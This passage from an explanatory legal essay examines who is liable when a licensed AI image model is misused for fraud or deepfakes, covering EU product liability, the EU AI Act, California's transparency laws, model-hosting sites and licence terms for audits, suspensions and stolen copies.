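To claim against the owner, she would have to show that the model was defective. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985, allows such claims for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a remote server, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, who is liable for defective products even without being careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), EU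 countries must adopt the rules by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

The directive wouldn't help this customer because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses such as a deposit.

The directive might help a colleague if the employee had instead made fake nude images of her and she then developed diagnosed depression, since it covers medically recognised psychological harm. She would have to prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some misuse, but the directive's examples involve distracted workers and children, so deliberate abuse is a harder case. She could argue that a reasonably safe image model would refuse such requests. If the court agreed, the employee's guilt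 would not reduce the compensation the owner owes her.

A claimant who had shown that her claim was plausible could demand relevant evidence from the owner. If the owner withheld it, the court would presume that the model was defective. The court could also presume a defect if she showed that one was likely and the technology made full proof excessively difficult. The owner could challenge either presumption.

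No contract can limit this liability toward an injured person. If both the owner and the licensee are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, and the owner and licensee can then use the indemnity to divide the cost between them.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, or from the lack of a safety update it could have supplied. An owner who hosts the model therefore remains exposed to liability for longer than one who has handed over the model file and can't update it.

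The directive also treats a licensee as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. But "control" includes changes that the manufacturer has authorised. The owner may therefore remain liable for a defect that a licensee introduced if the licence permits fine-tuning, and has a better defence if the licence forbids it. No court has yet had the chance to decide this.

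Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable instead.

### What an EU regulator can demand

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties, which public authorities enforce. It covers providers, wherever they are based, who put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, as the owner does here. A deployer uses a system in its professional activities, as the travel company does. If the travel company built its own image app on the model and sold it under its own brand, it would be the provider of that app.

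**Transparency.** The owner must make the system mark its images as AI-generated in a form that software can read. A deployer who uses the system to make a deepfake must disclose that the image is artificial. Convincing fake photographs of a real villa probably qualify as deepfakes, and the employee disclosed nothing. But it is doubtful whether the travel company broke the rule, because the employee was not acting on its behalf.

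COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark. The mark only has to show that an image is artificial, so an owner can comply without being able to trace a licensee.

**High-risk systems.** The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses such as ranking job applicants, and to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An amendment in force since July 2026, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Making brochures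 is not a high-risk use, so these duties would not apply to the travel company.

A licensee takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system under the Act, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in the licence that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

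A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The July amendment made breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Both duties belong to the part of the Act that has been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on them. A licensee that fine-tunes such a model doesn't usually become its provider, because European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at about a third of the computing used to train the original, far more than most licensees would use.

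This information passes mainly from the owner to the licensee. The Act does not give the owner of an image generator the right to learn which of the licensee's employees made a picture, so the owner has to secure that right in the licence.

**Investigations.** The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can demand documents, order access to the system, enter business premises and require a company to preserve records. It would have these powers over the model's owner in this example, but a national authority would normally deal with the travel company. The customer could complain to the authorities, but any fine would go to public funds, not to her.

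### What American law adds

In the United States, California has gone furthest in regulating what an owner must do about a licensee. But the 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence under its AI Transparency Act lasted less than two months. A new law, SB 1000, replaced it on 30 September 2026 with a procedure that Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes:

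1. When licensing a system, the owner tells the licensee about its duties under the Act.
2. If the owner knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the owner has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
3. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and supplying it, including every copy and modified version. The licensee must report which it did.
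4. If the licensee doesn't report, or admits to having done neither, the owner must inform California's attorney general.

Up to seven days can therefore pass between the owner's discovery and the licensee's deadline. The owner has no duty to monitor licensees or investigate what they do.

The villa fraud wouldn't start this procedure, because the employee used the model without modifying it. The Act could still help the customer learn whose model made the photographs. She could upload them to a free tool that the provider must offer, which reads the hidden disclosure. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The tool generally may not reveal personal information, but the travel company could compare the time of creation with its own logs.

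Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that individuals cannot sue under the California AI Transparency Act because only public authorities can enforce it, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Orrick's *Navigating the California AI Transparency Act* (2025) advised model owners to write a right to revoke into their licences. This is still good advice, because an owner who ends a licence to comply with the law might otherwise be sued for breach of contract.

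**Websites that distribute models.** From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate sites where its residents can download source code or weights. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these sites must not knowingly offer generative systems that lack the required disclosures.

Sites that host AI models have had few legal rules to follow. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made in 2022 by training another group's open model on posts from an extremist forum. It wrote more than 30,000 posts on that forum before Kilcher shut it off. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first proposed adding warnings and switching off the online demonstration, and the company later blocked access altogether.

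One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools but see this as a reason for more care, since one model can produce large amounts of harmful content. California's new rule would not have covered GPT-4chan, because the Act applies to images, video and audio but not text.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal court in Florida allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product. It also let her pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, so an owner who licenses a model to another company might face a similar claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether either company was liable. The case concerned harm to a user, and a court might be less willing to blame a developer for harm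 that a user deliberately did to someone else.

California's AB 316, which Metaverse Law lists among the state's new AI rules, has applied since January 2026. It bars people who develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law creates no new duty, and it would make no difference to the villa fraud, where a person chose to deceive.

| Rule | Hosted access | Distributed copy |
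|---|---|---|
| California's procedure for licensees | Applies if a licensee can modify the system | Applies, including to modified copies |
| California's rule for download sites | Does not apply | Applies from January 2027 |
| AB 316 | Applies | Applies |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Concerned a hosted service | Left open |
| EU product liability | Owner also answers for later defects in software it controls | Owner has a better defence if it can't update the copy |

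### Does the power to intervene create a duty?

Suppose the travel company's copy runs in protected hardware and needs a new key from the owner every week. The owner learns of the villa fraud on Monday, and the next key is due on Friday. If the owner sends the key and the employee defrauds someone else on Saturday, the second victim will ask why the owner didn't withhold it.

She argues that responsibility should grow with control. The owner knew about the fraud, could easily have paused the copy, and was earning money from the licence. EU law already reflects this view in places. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that can readily produce intimate images of real people without their consent if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct reported misuse. The amendment's explanatory text suggests that providers who keep effective control, for instance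 through a website, could track and report misuse. It says corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the model, so a company that published open weights would have less to do.

The opposing argument is that such a duty punishes careful owners, the ones who use marks and weekly keys. An owner who sells identical copies can truthfully say that it doesn't know who made the photographs and couldn't have stopped them. If marks and keys bring lawsuits, owners will stop using them. A broad duty to act could also become a duty to watch every licensee. Owners who fear liability would cut off customers on weak evidence, including some whom a mark had wrongly identified.

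As a compromise, California makes the duty depend on what the owner knows. This avoids compulsory surveillance but still rewards ignorance, because the procedure starts only if the owner can identify the licensee. The hidden disclosure that the state requires names only the provider, so an owner can obey the law and still be unable to identify the licensee.

On balance, an owner who receives a credible report of misuse should have to use any control it already has. An owner with only a mark would look up the licensee and pass on the complaint, while one with a weekly key might also have to withhold the key. Owners might leave copies unmarked to avoid this duty, so a law could require licensee marks in all commercial copies of models that can do serious harm. The fastest methods mark a copy in seconds, so the main objection would be the effect on licensees' privacy.

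### Protecting the licensee

An audit that finds the villa fraud would also show the owner what every other employee had typed into the model, perhaps including plans for next year's holidays. A hospital's logs could contain patients' details. The licence can limit this exposure by allowing an audit only after a specific incident and requiring that the logs go to an independent auditor. The owner would ask the auditor a narrow question, such as whether any login was used to create an image at 14:32 on 3 March, and receive only the answer.

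Morrison Foerster reports that SB 1000 also bars providers from making access to their systems conditional on personal information beyond what compliance strictly requires. This might prevent a hosted image service from demanding identity documents from all its users, which would protect their privacy but make it harder for the service to trace fraud. It is unclear how the clause applies to identity checks made for other purposes.

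**Contesting an accusation.** A licensee has more rights against a regulator than against the owner. Before the EU's AI Office can rule against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. These protections don't apply when the owner closes a licensee's account. California's procedure gives the licensee 96 hours to fix a problem, but only if the owner chooses to send a notice instead of ending the authorisation immediately.

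Licensees should therefore negotiate safeguards, such as requiring the owner to identify the images in question, allow a few days for a reply, let a neutral expert check the match, and pay compensation for a wrongful suspension. The more damage a mistake would do, the more evidence the owner should need. Pausing one employee's login for two days is easy to reverse, so a match and a credible complaint may be enough. Ending a licence that the whole company depends on should normally wait until the company has answered.

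The answer may change who looks guilty. If the travel company's logs show that someone used the employee's login from another country while the employee was at a meeting, the fraudster is probably an intruder, not the employee.

**Stolen copies.** A licence should treat a licensee who fails to protect a copy differently from one who misuses it. It could free the licensee from responsibility for what a thief does if the licensee took the agreed security measures and reported the theft within, say, 48 hours of discovering it. The owner would then issue a replacement with a new mark and require the licensee to delete the old copy. Any image made after that date with the old mark would point to the thief rather than the licensee.

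A dishonest licensee could abuse this rule by reporting a theft and then selling the old copy. The owner can reduce the risk by asking for access logs and a police report, and by looking more closely at any licensee who reports a second theft.
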